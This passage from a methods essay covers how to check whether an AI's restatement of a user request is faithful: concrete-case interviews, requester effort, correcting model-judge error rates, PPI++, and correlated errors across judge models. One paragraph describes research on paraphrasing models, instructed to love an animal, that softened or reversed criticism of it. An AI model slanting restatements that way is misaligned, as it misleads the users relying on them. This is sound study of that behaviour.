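Older studies also suggest that a complete formal text is difficult to check. *STL* (2023) reanalysed data from people who judged whether single sequences of events satisfied a specification. They did better than the paper's own participants, who judged whole specifications. But the numbers of right and wrong answers didn't differ significantly for invalid cases, which a check most needs to catch. *SQLucid* (2024) cites a study in which students easily got lost in long and complex database queries. A 26-person experiment in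 *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) found limits in existing ways for users to handle errors in complex queries. In *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (2023), Tian, Zhang and colleagues let users correct a plain-language explanation instead of the query itself.

Participants in the TiCoder and PICK studies worked from descriptions the researchers had written, not from their own requests, so they were closer to annotators than to requesters. The results are good evidence that concrete cases help people check a formal text, but they don't show how often a real requester would notice that a plain English restatement had left out a ban on booking.

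### Cases only separate the readings on offer

A model might propose four readings of the Lisbon request that all omit the ban on booking. The requester may then never get the chance to object, because the cases that distinguish these readings won't depend on whether the assistant may book.

In *Automating Requirements Formalization*, Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) present ARTEMIS, a tool that chooses cases to eliminate about half of the remaining candidates. It needed at most 11 cases to settle a requirement, compared with up to 93 for an earlier tool. However, software simulated the user by answering according to an expert's specification, so the test did not measure the effect of user mistakes or fatigue.

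The researchers also added the experts' specifications to the candidates, so a correct one was always available. Without that help, the model failed to produce a plausible specification for 14 per cent of the requirements, even with up to 1,000 attempts each. Before showing any cases, ARTEMIS splits the requirement into parts and asks the user to confirm that nothing has been omitted or added. This step again relies on the user's approval, so it has the usual weakness of approval. The researchers considered it too easy to count as effort and didn't test it on people.

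Prasad and colleagues suggest widening the range of readings by using several models, sampling one model repeatedly, altering the candidates and building in known human misconceptions. PICK also lets users add their own examples. For everyday requests, it seems sensible always to include a few cases in which the assistant books, pays for, sends or deletes something, even if no proposed reading mentions it. Software can calculate which cases separate two candidates in a formal language, but in English a person or a model has to write the cases, and a model may overlook the same things as the restater.

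### Changed minds, persuasion and cost

Requesters change their minds. In one of Mitra and colleagues' examples, a user asks for an Italian restaurant and then decides on Mexican food. A faithful restatement written before the change can look wrong to the user afterward. The evaluator should therefore record the requester's list when the restater writes, and start a new one if the request changes. Having some requesters write their list twice without seeing a restatement would also help show how much the lists vary anyway.

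A fluent restatement can also persuade the requester, who might see "three four-star hotels" and decide that four stars sounds nice. The assistant can then look for four-star hotels, but the restatement still added a condition the user hadn't set, as the earlier list shows. The evaluator should get that list before any results arrive, because someone who sees a lovely room already reserved may say they never minded the difference. To measure how easily requesters agree, the evaluator can show some of them a restatement with a known omission and count how many approve it. Nobody should act on those restatements, and the evaluator should tell participants about the omission afterwards.

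The effort required of users is the hardest objection to answer. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) report in *Eventually, Understanding* medians of 8, 10 and 13 classifications for problems with three, seven and nine candidates. In principle, four yes-or-no answers can separate nine candidates. PICK uses more because it requires repeated evidence before eliminating or accepting a candidate, which protects against slips. In TiCoder, a single wrong answer removes every correct program. Most users wouldn't answer 13 questions about a hotel search, so an evaluator has to choose between a short interview that is vulnerable to mistakes and a longer, more reliable one.

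Asking a random sample of requesters keeps the work manageable. If 20 per cent of restatements are unfaithful, a sample of 200 gives an estimate within about 5.5 percentage points of the true figure at the 95 per cent confidence level. But if only one request in ten contains a ban, the sample will include about 20 of them, too few to estimate reliably how often restatements omit the ban. The evaluator can include more such requests and reduce their weight in the overall figure. A larger sample won't correct for requesters who don't reply, because those who do may be unusually patient or annoyed.

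Another way to save effort is to ask only when a request seems ambiguous. The survey *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) suggests this for software tests, and says that comparing it with approving every test could clarify the trade-off between interruptions and unresolved errors. But if the restater is also used to flag ambiguity, requests that it misreads and classifies as clear will go unchecked. Some questions should therefore go to requesters chosen at random, whether or not their requests seemed ambiguous.

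## Measuring the errors of the judge

Requesters will answer only a limited number of questions, so in a large test a model usually has to judge most of the restatements. The evaluator can measure how often that model is wrong by running it on restatements whose correct verdict comes from an answer key, a requester or a careful human reader. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of research on getting web pages cited by AI search tools, accepts a model judge on these terms, as "a measured instrument".

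### Two error rates and a correction

Sensitivity is the share of unfaithful restatements that a judge flags, and specificity is the share of faithful ones that it passes. Papers on model judges often use the two words the other way round, because they treat "correct" as the positive verdict. If u is the true share of unfaithful restatements, then

flagged share = sensitivity × u + (1 − specificity) × (1 − u)

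The first term counts real errors and the second counts false alarms. Solving for u gives

u = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. For example, if a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 14 per cent of restatements as unfaithful, the estimated share that are actually unfaithful is (0.14 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 12 per cent.

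The formula works badly for the earlier judge, which shared the restater's rule and had a sensitivity of 0.10 and a specificity of 0.95. If it flags 6 per cent of restatements, the estimate is 0.01 / 0.05, or 20 per cent. If it flags 6.5 per cent, which is five more in a batch of 1,000, the estimate is 30 per cent. Chance alone can easily move the count by 15 in either direction, so the estimate could be anywhere from below zero to about 50 per cent. A small error in the judge's measured specificity is just as damaging. With 6 per cent flagged, a specificity of 0.94 would put the estimate at zero, and 0.96 would put it at 33 per cent.

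The problem is the denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) describes J as the slope of the measured share against the true share, and recommends it for choosing judges. The rule-sharing judge's J is only 0.05, so a 20-point difference between restaters moved its score by just one point. The correction multiplies that one point by 20 to recover the difference, but it also multiplies every inaccuracy by 20, so it can't make up for a judge that hardly detects the errors.

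### Is the judge worth using at all?

Someone has to label restatements by hand to estimate the judge's error rates, and the evaluator could use those labels alone to estimate the share of restatements that are unfaithful. Suppose a person labels 200 randomly chosen restatements and finds 40 unfaithful, and the judge assesses 10,000 others. The table compares three ways of using the labels, giving the 95 per cent margin of error for each, in percentage points, around an estimate of 20 per cent.

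| Method | Judge with sensitivity 0.80 | Judge with sensitivity 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Count the errors among the 200 and ignore the judge | ±5.5 | ±5.5 |
| Use the 200 to estimate the error rates, then apply the correction | ±5.0 | ±66 |
| Combine the labels and the judge with PPI++ | ±3.7 | ±5.5 |

The correction gains very little even with the better judge. If the batch had only 1,000 restatements, the corrected estimate's margin would be ±5.9, so the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge. Similarly, Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and found none accurate enough for the correction to beat a plain count of the same number of human labels. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. By their formula, if 20 per cent of restatements are unfaithful and the judge's two rates are equal, both rates must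 be about 89 per cent or higher for the correction to beat the plain count.

PPI++ is a refinement of a method called prediction-powered inference. It starts from the human count and adjusts it:

estimate = unfaithful share in the sample + λ × (flagged share in the batch − flagged share in the sample)

If the judge flags a larger share of the batch than of the sample, the sample probably contained fewer errors than usual, so the estimate goes up. The weight λ depends on how good the judge is, and is about 0.74 for the better judge here and 0.14 for the other. This is why a nearly useless judge does no harm. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found PPI++ the best-behaved of the methods tested. It also cites simulations in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) in which the advantage of PPI++ was largest for poor judges.

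Lee and colleagues show that PPI++ becomes biased if errors are more or less common among the labelled items than among the rest, so it works best with labels from a random sample of the current batch. The older correction can handle such a difference, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and can therefore be used with a fixed collection of labelled items.

### Why agreement between judges proves little

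Running a second judge and checking whether it agrees with the first takes much less work. In the invented figures below, two judges assess 1,000 restatements, and neither detects when a restatement omits a ban on booking.

| Restatements | Number | Judge A flags | Judge B flags | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | 40 | 38 | 38 | 36 |
| Ban dropped | 160 | 0 | 0 | 160 |
| Faithful | 800 | 10 | 10 | 790 |
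| Total | 1,000 | 48 | 48 | 986 |

Each judge flags only 38 of the 200 unfaithful restatements, a sensitivity of 19 per cent, even though the two agree on 98.6 per cent of all restatements and have a high Cohen's kappa of 0.85. Restatements that drop a ban raise the agreement, because the judges never differ on them.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) separates reliability, meaning consistent results, from validity, meaning that the results reflect what the researcher wants to measure. Agreement with another measure supports validity only if that measure is valid. The paper raises similar doubts about human labels, since researchers often give annotators vague definitions or none. Before labelling starts, an evaluator who uses human verdicts as the standard should therefore write down how to label ambiguous cases, such as whether a free hold counts as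 a booking. If the labellers and the judge both overlook bans that the restatement omits, the judge's sensitivity will look higher than it is.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) probably reports the best measurement for this purpose. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators per item counted as the correct answer. This task is close to judging a restatement, which is faithful when it and the request each follow from the other.

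All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. All nine gave the same verdict on 319 items, and 9.1 per cent of those verdicts were wrong.

Kohli converts this overlap into a number of effective votes. If k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, then

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

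With nine judges and a correlation (φ) of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of items, and the best single judge on 71.8 per cent. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94 per cent.

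Picking judges from different companies barely reduced the correlation between their errors, which averaged 0.389 between model families and about 0.44 within them. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the closest. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

These items are harder than most restatements, and some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But ambiguity doesn't explain everything, because on the 179 items where at least 80 per cent of the annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes. The models are no longer the latest, and the errors of newer ones might overlap less.

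*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even when they come from different companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choices. On another set, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

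More recently, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

Models sometimes disagree with a label because the label is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 models had failed, and found that some of the agreement among the models came from flaws in the test. It therefore makes sense to recheck a label that every judge disputes. But the evaluator should also recheck some undisputed labels, because otherwise corrections will only move the labels towards the judges' answers.

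### Two paraphrase checks

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) needed faithful paraphrases to test whether a model picks up another model's preferences from its wording alone (*You Didn't Have to Say It like That*). They told GPT-4.1 nano to love either dolphins or eagles and had it paraphrase sentences on neutral topics and sentences critical of that animal. GPT-4o-mini scored each paraphrase for fidelity, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less. GPT-5 mini then scored the remaining paraphrases again.

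The paper reports that GPT-5 mini rejected 1.1 to 2.1 per cent of the paraphrases the first judge had accepted, which it calls the "false discovery rate". GPT-5 mini also accepted 8 to 52 per cent of those the first judge had rejected, which the paper calls the "false negative rate". The paper treats GPT-5 mini's verdicts as correct in both rates. Neither rate gives the share of unfaithful paraphrases that the first judge accepted, but the paper's figures allow a rough calculation, still with GPT-5 mini as the standard.

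| Per 1,000 paraphrases | Neutral topics, dolphin-loving writer | Criticism of eagles, eagle-loving writer |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the first judge | 848 | 389 |
| Accepted by the first judge, rejected by the second | 17 | 6 |
| Rejected by both | 138 | 291 |
| Share of the second judge's rejections that the first judge missed | 11% | 2% |

The false discovery rates in these two columns are nearly the same, at 2.0 and 1.5 per cent, but the miss rates differ more than fivefold. When most items are good, a mediocre judge can therefore still have a low false discovery rate.

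Gisler and colleagues read the disputed paraphrases that the animal-loving writers had made of critical sentences. Seven of the 45 about dolphins and two of the 23 about eagles had softened or reversed the meaning. One turned a sentence about reallocating dolphin budgets into a call to redirect funds towards dolphins. The researchers put such shifts at 0.3 per cent of accepted paraphrases for dolphins and 0.1 per cent for eagles, but these figures are minimums, because nobody systematically checked the paraphrases that both judges had accepted. If GPT-5 mini caught only one in ten of the shifts that got past the first judge, the true rate for dolphins would be about 3 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that they lack human validation. Their strict filter was still a sensible choice, since they lost little by discarding good paraphrases.

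Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) checked paraphrases by hand in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* GPT-4.1 paraphrased 400 answers to users' prompts, and the researchers read a random 40 and judged 39 valid. That is 97.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 87 to 99.9 per cent, so the full set could contain anywhere from one or two bad paraphrases to around 50.

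GPT-5 mini flagged nine of the 400, or 2.25 per cent, which is close to the manual check's one failure in 40 but doesn't confirm it. The paraphrase that failed the manual check did so because the prompt required a unique answer, such as the name of a particular country, and GPT-5 mini was given only the two answers, not the prompt. One bad item is also too few to measure the judge's sensitivity, which could be anywhere from 2.5 to 100 per cent even if GPT-5 mini caught that item.

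A failure in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) has a similar cause. The question was which two terms describe weather, and the paraphrase replaced one of the options with a description, so that option was no longer a term. In both cases, the paraphrase looks acceptable until the reader sees the instruction it had to satisfy, so people who label restatements need to see the whole conversation.

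### Why a new restater needs a new check

A judge's sensitivity is an average over different kinds of error, so it depends on the mix of errors the restater makes. Suppose a judge catches 95 per cent of wrong dates and prices but only 20 per cent of omitted prohibitions, and has a specificity of 0.95. Suppose also that the developer measures the judge's error rates on the old restater and reuses them for a new one.

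| | Old restater | New restater |
|---|---|---|
| True share of unfaithful restatements | 15% | 20% |
| Share of those that drop a ban | 20% | 80% |
| Judge's actual sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Share flagged | 16.3% | 11.0% |
| Estimate using the old error rates | 15% | 8% |

The new restater is worse, but the corrected figures show it cutting errors by almost half.

Fiedler found a real reversal of this kind in biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but raw verdicts from two judges placed Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models widened those gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points. Both judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers (J of 0.09 and 0.18) than Qwen's (0.38 and 0.53). PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly placed Gemma ahead but overstated its lead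 as 14.9 and 13.7 points.

On mathematics questions, the judges' error rates for the two models didn't clearly differ, and the models were almost equally accurate. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 and 5.7 points behind. A small difference between two restaters is therefore weak evidence unless people have labelled restatements from each. Changing the judge takes less work, because the evaluator can run the new judge on restatements that people have already labelled.

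### Choosing what to label

The labelled sample has to include restatements that the judge passed, since any unfaithful ones it missed will be among them. The simplest design is a random sample of all the restatements, labelled by people who haven't seen the judge's verdicts.

If flags are rare, the evaluator can sample flagged and passed restatements separately, but then has to weight the results. In the rule-sharing judge's batch of 1,000, the judge flags 60 restatements and passes 940. A person labels all 60 flagged restatements and finds 20 unfaithful, then labels a random 140 of the rest and finds 27. Those 27 represent about 181 unfaithful restatements among the 940, so the judge's estimated sensitivity is 20 out of 201, or 10 per cent. Without weighting, the estimate would be 20 out of 47, or 43 per cent.

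The number of labels depends on the question. To estimate a proportion p within a margin d at the 95 per cent confidence level, the evaluator needs about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Estimating a sensitivity of around 0.80 with a margin of ten points takes 62 unfaithful restatements. If 20 per cent of restatements are unfaithful, a person would need to label about 310 chosen at random to find that many. A margin of five points requires 246 unfaithful restatements, or about 1,230 labels.

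Rare kinds of error need a sample of their own. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a judge catches at least 95 per cent of dropped bans takes at least 59 examples, and with only 59 the judge must catch them all. If one request in ten contains a ban and the restater drops a third of them, finding 59 examples would mean labelling about 1,770 random restatements. It is much quicker to pick out requests that contain bans and label only their restatements. Planted errors can fill gaps, with their results reported separately.

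The best division of labels also depends on the purpose. If the goal is to estimate the overall share of unfaithful restatements with the better judge, Lee and colleagues' rule would split 200 labels into roughly 67 unfaithful and 133 faithful ones. Most restatements are faithful, so small errors in specificity add up. An evaluator who mainly wants to know whether the judge misses bans should instead spend most of the labels on unfaithful restatements.

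The evaluator should also report the judge's sensitivity separately for each type of error. The instructions for human validators in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) contain a useful starting list: flipped negations, changed numbers, changed or missing names and dates, changed modality (such as "must" becoming "should"), reversed comparisons, swapped subjects and objects, and other omissions, weakenings or additions. The validators rated naturalness separately from meaning, which keeps clumsy wording from counting as an error.

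The final labels must come from restatements that nobody used to write or adjust the judge's prompt. The report should give the number of labels of each type, the judge's sensitivity and specificity with their intervals, and both the raw and the corrected share of unfaithful restatements. If J is close to zero, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than searching for an estimator that gives a more favourable result.
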